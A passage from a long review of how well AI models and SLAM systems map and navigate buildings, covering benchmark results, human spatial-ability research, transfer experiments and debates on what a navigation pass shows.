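The notepad made Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol explore less. Each stopped with rooms unvisited in 74% of runs with the notepad, compared with 21% and 10% respectively without it. This is probably because they lost track of which rooms they had already listed. With the notepad, each model gave a second name to a room it had already mapped slightly more than once per run on average, which almost never happened without the notepad. A model looking for a known total of five rooms would stop after entering four if it had listed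 one of them twice. In SLAM, failing to recognise a place that has already been mapped is called a missed loop closure. The models could have avoided it by comparing their coordinates with those already on the notepad.

Multiplying the share of objects seen by the share of those that reached the final map gives a rough figure for how much of the building each map contained. By this measure, the notepad helped Claude, which scored 44% with it and 34% without, and hurt GPT-6 Sol, which scored 38% with it and 45% without. It made no real difference to Gemini, which scored just over 70% either way.

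Without the notepad, the open-weight models' maps contained 29% of the objects they had seen, 27 points fewer than with it. Objects the models never wrote down account for 15 of those points, and objects they wrote down but later dropped account for the other 12. Claude wrote down 55% of what it saw and kept 76% of that, while Gemini wrote down 91% and kept 97%. La Malfa and colleagues call the dropped entries forgetting, but the earlier pictures were still in the conversation, and no run exceeded the model's context limit. A model asked to list over a hundred objects may also just give a shorter list. The models kept fewer objects in larger buildings, though this trend was no longer statistically significant without the four schools.

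As a baseline for the position errors, a model that recorded each object at the model's own location when it first saw the object would be about 3 metres off. Seven of the eight open-weight models did worse than that with the notepad. The three commercial models did much better, and Gemini's error of about 60 centimetres is small enough to find a chair again but too large to steer between two chairs.

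### Noise, darkness and swapped names

La Malfa and colleagues repeated the notepad runs under difficult conditions. With motion noise, the robot's moves are inexact and the position it reports to the model drifts, like real odometry. At the stronger setting, the reported position was typically 0.88 metres out by the end of a commercial model's run. The objects on those models' maps were only 0.23 metres further out than in the original runs, partly because the models had recorded many of them before much drift built up. The error in object positions grew by about 12% for Claude and GPT-6 Sol and by 60% for Gemini, which had the smallest error to begin with. These scores do not show whether any model used a familiar object to correct its estimate of its position, as a SLAM program would.

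Darkness mainly made the models worse at recording the objects they saw. At emergency-lighting levels, the share of objects that the commercial models saw fell by 12 percentage points, while the share of those objects that they mapped fell by 31 points. Dense smoke mainly reduced how many objects they saw, with a drop of 39 points when visibility was down to 2.5 metres.

The researchers also tested whether the models chose a gathering room by its contents or by its name. After each run, they swapped the chosen room's name with another room's, so a living room might become a bedroom. They left the lists of objects, the doors and the picture unchanged, then asked for the decision again. The three commercial models switched to the room that now had the name of their first choice in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when asked again without a swap. For the open-weight models, the figures were 33%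 and 9%. Gemini 4 Argon was unaffected, while GPT-6 Sol switched in 35% of runs, compared with 4% without the swap.

The swap also changed the room names in the model's notes on its last three steps, so the model may have been relying on what it had written earlier. Even so, a map is not much use for making decisions if a room's label can override the objects recorded under it.

### The newest models with full reasoning

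Two tests from late 2026 used the newest models at a very high reasoning setting. In *SpatialScout*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had models move a camera around 80 simulated indoor scenes and submit 3D coordinates for the centres of 3,140 objects. The models received a list of the objects, the camera's exact pose for every picture, and a tool that calculates a point's position once the model has marked it in two or more pictures.

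The evaluation program places a box of the object's true size at the submitted centre and measures its overlap with the true box, in the same way as for occupancy grids but by volume. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 50%, so the submitted centre of a 9-centimetre-wide mug has to be within 3 centimetres of the true centre to score that. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 42%, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 33%. Claude's boxes overlapped the true ones at least slightly for 77% of objects, but by more than 90% for only 3%.

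These percentages understate how accurate the maps are. In one scene, Claude Opus 5.5 placed all 35 objects with an average error of 7.3 centimetres, but its overlap score was only 53%.

*SpatialScout-V2* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) moved the task to recordings of 100 real homes, where the model chose among fixed camera positions. Claude Opus 5.5's average overlap fell to 22.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's to 15.5%. GPT-6 Astra was nearly as accurate as Claude on the objects it submitted (21.7% against 22.6%) but left many out. The drop does not measure the effect of real images alone, because the two sets of scenes contain different objects and the simulation hid everything not on the list.

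Some of the newest models still lose accuracy when they explore for themselves. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models answer spatial questions after gathering views. Given the views from an ideal route, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.6, while people given such views scored 82.5. When the models chose their own views, GPT scored 68.7 and Claude scored 74.0. Claude scored 44.1 without any views, so part of each score reflects guesses about ordinary places. On these questions, the models' main weakness is finding the right views, whereas in *Theory of Space*, GPT-5.2 lost more accuracy by misreading pictures.

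### Places that can't be searched by wandering

None of the EMRD buildings has more than six rooms. In *ForagerSim*, Musil, Kotík and colleagues (2026) show how much the size and shape of a place can affect whether a test requires a map. They compared two trained agents, a conventional frontier explorer and one human player in eight simulated worlds, but did not test general-purpose models. Of the trained agents, PPO has no memory and DreamerV3 has a learned memory.

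PPO, DreamerV3, the frontier explorer and the human player all found nearly every object in a well-connected maze from an existing memory test. PPO's success shows that an agent can search this maze by wandering. In a maze with four long arms, each leading to a smaller maze, PPO scored 504 points and DreamerV3 777, compared with 1,868 for the frontier explorer and 1,895 for the human player. The trained agents kept getting lost in one of the smaller mazes. But explicit maps also have a weakness. The frontier explorer treats every obstacle as fixed, so it scored only 152 in a world where movable rubble blocked the doorways, while DreamerV3 scored 984.

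In another task, the agent had to visit a distant well, return to a home well, and repeat. Musil and colleagues at first gave the agents their position relative to the start, and DreamerV3 learned to head for (0, 0) while dodging obstacles, much as a desert ant runs home. When the researchers withheld the position, DreamerV3 scored 272 in the four-armed maze, against 1,133 for the human player.

### What each test supplies

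Tests of general-purpose models differ a good deal in the navigational help they provide. EMRD, for example, gives models the same kind of coordinates that let DreamerV3 get home without a map.

| Test | Position | Other help | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoDyn-Bench* | None in the main test | A choice of answers | Judging movement over three seconds |
| *Theory of Space* | Not supplied, but moves are exact | Number of rooms, names of objects | Exploring, tracking position, mapping |
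| *Thinking on Maps* | Observations on a symbolic grid | Destinations and routes | Remembering and reasoning |
| EMRD | Position and heading at every step, exact except under motion noise | Number of rooms, and a notepad in some runs | Exploring, recognising objects, mapping |
| *SpatialScout*, both versions | Exact camera pose | List of objects, triangulation tool | Choosing views, matching and locating objects |

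EMRD and *SpatialScout* therefore mostly test mapping from known poses rather than full SLAM. EMRD's motion noise makes the poses less certain, but the model still receives odometry in metres and doesn't have to estimate it from the images.

*Theory of Space* requires the model to track its own position, and in the visual version the models did this better than they mapped the objects. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% for its heading and 74% for its position. But every turn in the test is an exact multiple of 90° and every move ends beside an object the model has chosen, so the model faces less drift than a real robot. The results of *EgoDyn-Bench* suggest that models would do considerably worse if they had to estimate continuous movement from video, although that benchmark tested older models and used a camera mounted on a car.

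## Does skill at mapping go together with other spatial skills?

A system that maps a building well may be good at spatial tasks in general, or only at mapping. If mapping and other spatial skills are related, systems that do well at one should tend to do well at the others, and training in one should improve the others. Psychologists have long looked for such correlations in people, but researchers have only recently begun to look for them in AI systems.

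### How spatial abilities group in people

The usual method is *factor analysis*. Researchers give many people many tests and calculate the correlation between every pair. When several tests correlate strongly, they assume that a hidden quantity, called a *factor*, affects them all. Each test's *loading* is its correlation with the factor. If two tests share only that factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.75 and 0.54 imply a correlation of about 0.41. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 56% for a loading of 0.75.

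The review *Individual Differences in Spatial Abilities* (2012) reports that such studies gave strong evidence that spatial ability differs from general intelligence and consists of several partly separate abilities. Most of the tests concerned small objects. In a typical one, the test-taker works out what a shape would look like from another side.

*Spatial abilities at different scales* (2006), by Hegarty, Montello and colleagues, compared people's scores on aptitude tests with how well they learned the layout of a place, using measures such as estimates of distance and direction. These small-scale and large-scale skills overlapped only partly, so someone who is good at mentally rotating objects may still get lost in a city. *Sex Differences in Using Spatial and Verbal Abilities Influence Route Learning Performance* describes a study that suggests one link between them. Scores on object-based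 tests predicted how accurately people pointed to unseen places outdoors, but only indirectly, through their skill at imagining a scene from another viewpoint.

A much larger study found more overlap. In *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence*, Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2020) tested 2,660 British twins aged 19 to 22. All took six tests in a virtual environment, including map reading, remembering a route and navigating by landmarks, and 1,978 also took ten object-based tests, such as mental rotation and paper folding.

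All the tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.17 to 0.56. A model with three factors, named navigation, object manipulation and visualisation, fitted the scores best. These factors correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.95, and a general spatial factor accounted for 79% of the variation in the navigation factor. Factors correlate more strongly than tests because they leave out measurement error and whatever is specific to one test. An examiner who has only one test has to rely on the lower correlations between tests, and even at 0.56, one score accounts for only 31% of the variation in the other.

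Malanchini and colleagues also estimated the influence of genes by checking how much more alike identical twins' scores were than those of fraternal twins. Genetic differences accounted for 84% of the variation in the general spatial factor, and 45% of that genetic variation was independent of general intelligence. Environmental influences were mostly specific to single tests. The twins took all the tests on a computer, which may have made navigation look more like the object-based skills than it would in a real town.

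These results don't really contradict Hegarty and colleagues, since a common factor that accounts for 79% of navigation still allows some separation. *Shared and Distinct Neural Bases of Large- and Small-Scale Spatial Ability*, which pools brain-imaging studies, also proposes a model with shared and separate parts.

People's spatial skills probably correlate because people have the same kind of brain and spend their childhood moving around rooms and handling objects. ORB-SLAM, whose designers wrote its geometry by hand, has no such background in common with a language model trained mostly on text. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* similarly advises against using what we know of biological minds to predict which skills a model will have. Spatial cognition is considered a prerequisite for higher cognition in animals, yet the models tested in the paper failed basic spatial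 tests at a time when AI was already solving olympiad geometry problems.

### Opposite strengths

A system can be very good at one spatial skill and poor at another. A SLAM program can track a camera to within a few centimetres but can't answer a question such as "Where is the stove?" General-purpose language models can often answer such questions but are poor at judging movement.

SLAM programs do well at tracking but can't answer the questions at all, whereas language models do better on the questions than at tracking. This means that tracking isn't just the harder task, and that no single scale of spatial ability ranks both systems correctly.

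We can't conclude much from the SLAM program's failure to answer, because it has no means of answering. Its map may contain everything the answer requires except the names of the objects. The models in *Theory of Space* answered well once they had a true map, so a SLAM program that also labelled objects could supply them with one, and the combined system might do well at both tasks. An examiner who tested only the combined system could not tell that its two skills came from separate components.

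### Uneven scores within one model

A single model can also be good at one spatial skill and poor at another. The SPACE benchmark, from *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, has five large-scale tasks and ten small-scale ones, most of them based on tests from psychology. For the large-scale tasks, the model first watches a walk through one of ten simulated environments. Most tasks also have a text version, in which rows of characters represent the scene. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, in per cent.

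| Task | People, pictures | GPT-4o, pictures | GPT-4o, text | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to a landmark | 82.8 | 32.0 | 28.7 | 25 |
| Picking the right map | 96.6 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 25 |
| Finding a shortcut (SPL) | not tested | 6.4 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Mental rotation | 78.5 | 33.3 | 41.9 | 25 |
| Taking another perspective | 80.0 | 26.5 | 55.5 | 25 |
| Finding targets among distractors | 95.0 | 70.2 | 98.8 | 25 |
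| Completing a maze seen from above | not tested | 10.4 | 21.5 | 0 |

With first-person pictures, GPT-4o scored close to chance on the large-scale tasks. Giving it a view from above raised its success weighted by path length (SPL) for finding shortcuts to 25.9% but didn't help it judge directions. When the tasks were presented as text, it matched people at finding targets but completed only about a fifth of the mazes. This combination of scores would be very unusual in a person.

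These scores are about two years old, and newer models have improved greatly, as their results in *Seeking in Space* showed. *SpatialCLI* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 70.3% on MindCube, the test of layouts seen from a few viewpoints, up from 59.7% for GPT-5. It also scored 79.2% on a depth test but only 52.7% on questions about camera motion. On 516 questions that require several skills at once, such as locating objects and judging depth, it scored 48.8%, where guessing would give about 17%. The newer model's scores are still uneven, but the tests differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show which skill is weakest.

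VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions of eight types about videos of indoor scenes. *Feeling the Space* (Shi and Shin, 2026) lists the scores of eleven systems on it. InternVL3-78B scores highest at estimating distances in metres (53.7%) but second-lowest at planning routes (28.9%). Gemini 1.5 Pro scores highest at planning routes (36.0%) but only 30.9% at estimating distances.

Across all eleven systems, the correlation between the two skills is only 0.11. This is weak evidence that the skills are separate, because the route-planning scores are all low, between 26% and 36%, which leaves little variation for another skill to correlate with.

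In the Spatial Competence Benchmark, Vira and Harris sort their 22 tasks into three groups. *Axiomatic* tasks require working out a structure from exact rules, *constructive* tasks require building an object that meets several constraints, and *planning* tasks require a series of actions. The table gives percentage accuracy without external tools.

| Group | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
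|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | 49.3 | 81.3 | 74.7 |
| Constructive | 30.2 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Planning | 27.5 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Overall | 34.9 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

Vira and Harris take the shared ordering as a sign that the groups really do differ in difficulty. But GPT-5.2's planning score is only 2 points below its constructive score, and scores vary far more within the groups than between them. For example, two planning tasks involve reshaping terrain. GPT-5.2 scored 100% at making rain collect in the right places, which often takes only one well-placed basin, and 0% at levelling ground with a series of explosions.

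Gemini and GPT-5.2 also differed widely on individual tasks, despite their tie. Gemini scored 96% at packing blocks and 33% at Shikaku, a puzzle about dividing a grid into rectangles. GPT-5.2 scored 33% at packing and 100% at Shikaku. Packing has only nine instances and Shikaku only six, so the exact figures mean little, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to luck. A user could not tell from an overall score which of the two models to trust with a particular spatial problem.

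### Do models that are good at one spatial skill tend to be good at others?

Spatial skills can share a common factor even when scores on them are uneven. Everyone in a group might find mazes harder than spotting targets, while the people who are best at one are also best at the other. To check for a common factor in machines, researchers have to compare the scores of many models.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 27 abilities in *SpatialTree*, grouping the abilities into four levels. From lowest to highest, the levels are perception (for example of size, distance and motion), mental mapping (which includes memory for layouts), mental simulation (which includes planning) and acting in an environment. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 50.1 overall. Abilities on the top two levels correlated strongly with one another, while those on the lowest level correlated weakly.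 They concluded that complex tasks rely on overlapping basic skills, and that the basic skills are largely independent.

Motion perception is the ability in this test closest to odometry. Across the 13 models in the published table, it correlates with memory at only 0.36 and with planning at 0.30, while memory and planning correlate with each other at 0.66. This fits the pattern Xiao and colleagues describe and suggests that a model's skill at tracking movement is a poor guide to its other spatial skills.

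The evidence is thin, though. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models are also not independent, because four are versions of Gemini 2.5 and five belong to the Qwen family. Planning and open-ended exploration correlate at 0.78, but this falls to 0.54 without Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weak correlations between basic skills may also come partly from noise. Most motion scores lie between 22 and 33, and if much of the difference between them is due to chance, they can't correlate strongly with anything.

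The SPACE results look more like the effect of a common factor. For the ten language models that took the text version, average large-scale and small-scale scores correlate at 0.97, higher than any of the correlations between factors in the twin study. But the common factor may have little to do with space, because the ten range from small open models to the best commercial ones of 2024, and larger, better-trained models tend to do better at most things. Finding shortcuts correlates at 0.91 with spotting target characters in a grid, which is a test of attention, and at 0.79 with picking the right map. If the common factor were skill at mapping, we would expect the correlation with picking the right map to be higher, though ten models are too few to say which correlation really is.

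Malanchini and colleagues could separate spatial ability from general intelligence because they also had the twins' scores on verbal and non-verbal tests. Neither SPACE nor *SpatialTree* corrects for general ability, so a correlation between two spatial skills across models may only mean that some models are better overall. The correlation also depends on which systems are included. Adding a few SLAM programs to the ten language models would make the correlation between tracking a camera and answering questions much lower, and probably negative.

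### Does training in one skill improve the others?

Transfer experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare a model with a version of itself. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on general data mixed with questions about particular basic skills, and compared it with the same model trained on general data alone. One skill was recognising the same point in two views, which a SLAM system's front end must also do. The table shows the change in score, in points.

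| Extra training in | Geometry | Motion | Memory | Causal reasoning | Open exploration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | +3.2 | −2.0 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Matching points between views | −3.2 | −4.7 | +2.9 | −5.4 | +9.4 | +0.2 |
| Distance, size and matching | +4.6 | +0.7 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Distance, size, matching and motion | +7.7 | −4.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +9.4 | +2.3 |

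Xiao and colleagues describe this as strong transfer from low-level to high-level skills, with interference among the low-level ones. The best evidence for the transfer is that training in matching improved exploration. But that gain shrank to 2 points when they added distance and size questions, then returned in full when they also added motion questions. Adding motion questions also left the model 4 points worse at motion than the baseline. Changes of a few points in this table are therefore hard to interpret, and the overall gains are small.

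In *CaMo*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that are good at spatial questions also understand how the camera moved. Their test used 198 multiple-choice questions from VSI-Bench. A model describes each short segment of a video, including the camera's movement, without seeing the question. A separate language model then answers the question from the descriptions alone.

SpatialLadder-3B is the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial questions. The training raised its VSI-Bench score from 29.4% to 45.7% when it answered directly. But when a second model answered from its descriptions, the score fell from 44.4% to 32.8%, or 23 fewer correct answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that SpatialLadder learned shortcuts that suit the benchmark. It may also have become worse at writing long descriptions, although its scores on a separate test of describing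 camera motion hardly changed. In either case, the training improved its answers to questions about rooms but not its descriptions of movement through them.

Huang and colleagues then trained the same base model on 30,000 examples, a third of them descriptions of scenes and camera motion and the rest spatial questions. The resulting model, CaMo-3B, gained 19.3 points on benchmarks with familiar types of question but only 3.8 on three benchmarks with unfamiliar types. (Averaging the individual benchmarks' scores shows the same contrast, with gains of about 23 and 5 points.) It lost 2.3 points on the simplest geometric questions in one of the three unfamiliar benchmarks.

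Even the small gain on unfamiliar questions may not come from learning about camera motion, because two-thirds of the training consisted of spatial questions. Testing this would require a version trained on those questions alone. SpatialLadder, which was trained without the camera descriptions, scored higher than CaMo-3B on the familiar question types.

Shi and Shin gave their model, Motion-MLLM, direct information about movement by adding readings from an inertial sensor to the video. The benchmark videos came without such readings, so Shi and Shin calculated them from the true camera path and added realistic noise. Motion-MLLM scored 58.2 on VSI-Bench, compared with 48.4 for Spatial-MLLM, a similar model without the sensor. The advantage was 16.0 points for distances in metres and 9.2 for relative directions, but only 2.3 for the sizes of objects and 2.2 for planning routes. On 120 questions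 about videos with real sensor recordings, Motion-MLLM scored 49.0 and the best competing model scored 39.9.

The pattern of gains makes sense because an inertial sensor can resolve scale, which is uncertain from a single camera. A model needs less help with the size of a chair, which it can guess from knowing what chairs are like. Motion-MLLM's results show that information about movement helps with some spatial questions, as *EgoDyn-Bench* also found when it gave models a table of speeds. But Motion-MLLM did not have to learn to estimate its movement from the images, so its results do not show that learning odometry makes a model better at anything else.

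Navigation training comes closer to testing that. In *LASAR*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to follow route instructions in simulated buildings, then tested it on VSI-Bench without further training. A second version also answered questions along the way, such as where it was or what it would see next. The full method added several training objectives. The main one makes the agent's internal states more alike when two experiences give the same answer to equivalent questions, and less alike when the answers differ. Figures are in per cent.

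| Training | VSI-Bench, multiple choice | VSI-Bench, numerical | R2R-CE, success | R2R-CE, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 40.1 | 35.5 | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| Navigation and questions | 42.5 | 47.6 | 55.3 | 47.4 |
| Full method | 43.5 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 53.9 |

The three versions scored 37.8, 44.8 and 48.9 on VSI-Bench. The first score is slightly above GPT-4o's 34.0, but Tang and colleagues give no score for the agent before navigation training, so the contribution of navigation is unknown. The later gains came from answering questions and from the added objectives. Because the agent had never seen VSI-Bench, these gains are better evidence of transfer than CaMo-3B's gains on familiar questions. However, nearly all of the improvement was in numerical estimates, and Huang and colleagues warn that VSI-Bench's numerical questions are especially open to shortcuts. Multiple-choice accuracy,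 which covers directions and routes, rose by only 3.4 points.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Learning to answer questions left the success rate on R2R-CE almost unchanged and lowered SPL by 5 points. The full method raised the success rate by 2.2 points over navigation training alone, which is about as much as chance could produce on a test of this size.

In *LASAR*, the version trained on navigation and questions reached its goal on 57.3% of the trips in which it got at least one answer wrong. That is about the same as its success rate on ordinary trips, so its answers seem to have had little to do with its navigation. The full version reached its goal on only 35.2% of its trips with a wrong answer, far below its usual 57.0%. Tang and colleagues treat the lower figure as a sign of more robust navigation, which is hard to follow, since trips with a wrong answer failed more often.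 A better reading is that the full version used the same internal representation for answering and navigating, so an error in it tended to spoil both. Difficult buildings could also make both go wrong, but the earlier version navigated the same buildings and showed no such link.

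## What may be concluded from a pass, and which further tests would show more?

So far there is only weak evidence that machines that map well also have other spatial skills. An examiner who watches a system find its way through a building therefore has to decide how much to infer from that one success, and there are good arguments both for inferring a lot and for inferring very little.

### The case for navigation as evidence

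Finding the way through an unfamiliar building requires a system to combine information over time. After five minutes of walking, the direction back to the entrance depends on every turn since the start, and usually no single picture shows it. Navigation is also easy to check, because the robot either reaches the stairs or doesn't. The robot has to notice and correct its mistakes, since an early one causes trouble later in the route.

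Some critics of existing benchmarks hold that examiners can test spatial intelligence only in a system with a body. Animals perceive space in order to move through it, they argue, and a still image lacks some of the best cues to depth, such as near objects shifting faster than distant ones as the viewer moves. On this view, a benchmark of still images measures how well a model matches visual patterns. The critics would instead score a mobile robot on how systematically it explores, how it recovers from hitting an obstacle and whether its map stays consistent. In *From reactive to cognitive*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a similar "embodied Turing test" for spatial cognition, which might require agents to adapt to changes in their surroundings, describe routes of several steps and solve problems together.

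The critics are right about still images, but a system can get cues from movement without having its own body. A SLAM program gets them from a recording that somebody else made. Forced detours in text were enough to reveal the faults in the taxi models, without a robot. A body lets a system choose its views and exposes it to the results of its errors. But having a body and mapping a home doesn't show wider spatial competence, since many robot vacuum cleaners do the same.

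### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the best-known reason for not inferring much from a pass. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its *priors* (what it has before it starts), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it was prepared for. Skill is only the output of this process. With unlimited priors or experience, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be almost unable to generalise.

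Suppose two systems map an unfamiliar office with the same ATE. Engineers gave one a camera model, a loop detector and a least-squares solver. The other had none of these and learned to map from a few hours in other buildings. By Chollet's definition, the second system is far more intelligent because it reached the same skill with much less preparation.

ORB-SLAM resembles the first system. It learns the layout of each new office within minutes, but it will never learn to do anything except map and track. Trained agents more often get their skill from experience. The blind agents practised for about two billion steps, which would take a person more than sixty years at one step a second without sleep.

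One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes Chollet's definition but doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles that puts the definition into practice, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle and not intelligence in general.

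That is an objection about *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack validity because it leaves out part of the ability, as ATE leaves out planning and recognising objects. It can also reward something else, as Habitat did when agents gained points by sliding along walls. SLAM tests have both problems as measures of spatial competence. If we only want to know whether a robot can map a warehouse, they are much more valid, and it doesn't matter whether the robot learned the skill or its designers built it in.

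### Competence and performance

A failed test can also mislead. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The usual worry about benchmarks is that two systems can perform alike for different reasons. But two systems that know the same things can also perform differently, because something superficial gets in the way of one of them.

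Babies drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists put on a puppet show for them, they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface, because they expected the floating object to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them sign language, and he still failed to learn its grammar.

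Firestone draws three rules for fair comparison from experiments on image recognition: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In a mapping test, the examiner could withhold the simulator's exact coordinates, since people don't have them. People could watch the same ten frames of driving video as the model, without feeling the car turn. The model could write down coordinates while people place objects on a floor plan.

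These precautions would change some of the results already described. For example, an examiner who tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 only with a notepad would have underestimated its ability to explore.

Examiners can also judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias described in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Kuipers (2006) found that people's sketch maps and verbal directions usually get the connections between places right but tend to be inaccurate about distances and directions. Some robots use similar knowledge. According to *The internal maps of insects*, a practical solution for self-driving cars is to work out only the local geometry and join the pieces in a network. Examiners who ask for distances in metres should therefore report people's measured scores on the same test.

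Some failures can't be excused this way. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. No human limitation explains people's advantage, and the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did, so he concludes that the networks failed because they lacked the ability.

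### Is a SLAM map a cognitive map?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Michael Rescorla, describes cognitive maps as mental representations of the layout of the environment. It reports a broad consensus that mammals, and possibly some insects, navigate with them. This definition requires very little. According to the entry, it is not evident that cognitive maps contain predicates or equivalents of "and", "or" and "not", and animal navigation does not seem to involve deduction.

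SLAM-like computation seems to be enough for a cognitive map if the definition doesn't require the map to be mental. A SLAM map represents a layout, doesn't depend on the current viewpoint, and lets a planner find new routes. No navigation test can settle whether a program can have mental states.

But a system can have a cognitive map in this sense and still understand very little. An ordinary map can show an exit beyond the kitchen or an exit behind the stairs, but it can't show that the exit is in one of those places without showing which. A particle filter can keep both possibilities by storing two maps, but then the program that manages the maps represents the "or", and neither map does. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that cognitive maps are non-conceptual, unlike beliefs. If they are right, a rat or a robot could know the way to the exit without a concept of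 an exit.

*Predictive Learning Induces Probabilistic Cognitive Maps* provides evidence that a system can learn the localisation half of SLAM without anyone programming it in. The researchers trained a simulated agent to predict what it would see next from noisy images and noisy signals about its own movement. The agent's internal states came to resemble the probabilities that an ideal statistical observer would assign to each possible pose.

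It may be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a map. Biologists have argued for decades about whether insects have one, and Dhein (2023) rejects the view, which he attributes to Rescorla and others, that the biologists are merely confused about definitions. A Santa Fe Institute summary of his work describes a stalemate in which each side can explain the experiments with its own model, and suggests that a better understanding of insects' nervous systems would help to settle it. AI researchers have an advantage because they can change a system's internal states and watch what it does, as they did when they edited a taxi model's internal representation of its position.

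### When the agent calls a mapping program

BSC-Nav, presented by Ruan and colleagues in August 2025, combines general-purpose models with separate mapping and planning programs. It keeps a list of landmarks with their coordinates and descriptions, and a "cognitive map" that divides space into small cubes and stores visual features for each. If the goal is a toaster that isn't on the list, a language model can infer that it is probably near the stove. For a more detailed request, an image generator produces a picture of what the target might look like, and the system searches for the cubes that best match it. A planner guides the robot to each likely place, and GPT-4o checks whether the target is there.

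In one set of simulated homes, BSC-Nav found common objects in 78.5% of trials, 24 points more than the best earlier system Ruan and colleagues compared it with. In a real two-storey space of about 200 square metres, the robot reached each of 15 targets in at least three trials out of five. The paper also reports a success rate of 38.5% and an SPL of 53.1% on R2R-CE. These two figures can't both be right, because SPL can't exceed the success rate under the paper's formula.

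BSC-Nav receives its pose as an input, so the language model did not have to estimate its position. In simulation, the planner used the simulator's own 3D model of the building. On the real robot, a conventional SLAM program with a laser scanner supplied the pose and the floor map, and a person had first driven the robot around by remote control. BSC-Nav also explored each simulated building before the trials began, whereas an ObjectGoal agent usually has to search during the trial. Some of the 24-point lead may therefore come from this preparation.

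MIT's DAAAM divides the work in a similar way. Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone (2025), in *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, explain how it builds a *scene graph*, a map whose nodes are objects, patches of walkable ground and larger regions. It works in four stages:

1. A mapping program picks out objects in the images, tracks them and places them in 3D, ten times a second.
2. An optimiser finds roughly the smallest number of frames that together show every object, allows one more, and chooses the frames with the best views.
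3. A captioning model describes all the objects in those frames in a batch, which is about ten times as fast as describing them singly.
4. When someone asks a question, a language model searches the graph with tools that find objects by description, look up regions or report where the robot was.

Gorlo and colleagues tested DAAAM on recordings of up to 36 minutes and 1.6 kilometres. It answered 71% of yes-or-no questions correctly, against 46% for the best rival. Its answers about where something was were off by an average of 42 metres, against 53 metres for the best rival. Every system received the true poses, so drift can't explain the 42 metres. The language model probably often chose the wrong object. In another test, DAAAM had to find the right objects for every step of a task, and it succeeded on 11% of tasks.

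In June 2026, MIT's announcement on WebWire, *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?*, quoted Carlone as saying that a robot must "reason about time and space the same way humans do", and that this is essentially what DAAAM does. These results don't support so strong a claim.

Two of DAAAM's weaknesses illustrate Firestone's distinction. It had difficulty answering questions about whether the robot had been driving on the left side of the pavement. The graph contained the answer, but the language model's tools made it hard to extract, so a better tool might be enough to fix this. The second weakness, which *Worth Remembering* (2026) points out, is deeper. DAAAM records the state of a place at each moment but keeps no separate record of events, so it may lack the information to answer a question such as "Who dropped the vase?"

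### Whose competence is it?

When BSC-Nav finds a toaster, we could credit the language model, the mapping program or the whole system. The mapping program records where things are, the language model supplies the knowledge that toasters tend to be near stoves, and neither would find the toaster alone. If the question is what the robot can do, the credit belongs to the whole system. People's brains also divide navigation among several parts, and we still say that people can navigate.

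The objection is that a driver who follows a phone's directions gets across a strange city but would be lost without the phone. We would say that the driver and phone together can cross the city, but that the driver doesn't know the way. An AI agent's mapping program might be more like a part of its brain or more like the phone, depending on whether the agent always has it.

The distinction hardly matters to someone buying a robot, as long as the parts work together. It matters a great deal to a developer who wants to put the same language model into a cheaper robot without a laser scanner, and to an investigator finding out why a robot drove into a glass door. It also matters to anyone measuring the progress of general-purpose models, because a better mapper could raise the combined score while the model stayed the same.

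Examiners can separate the contributions of the mapper and the language model by replacing one at a time. *Theory of Space* gave models the true map in place of their own and found that they reasoned about a layout much better than they mapped it. The opposite experiment would keep the same mapper, pair it with a weaker language model, and measure how much the score fell.

A harder case would be a model that decides for itself that it needs SLAM, installs or writes a program, calibrates the camera and checks the result. That is much closer to acquiring a skill in Chollet's sense, and the model would deserve credit. But this might be better evidence of programming skill than of a sense of space.

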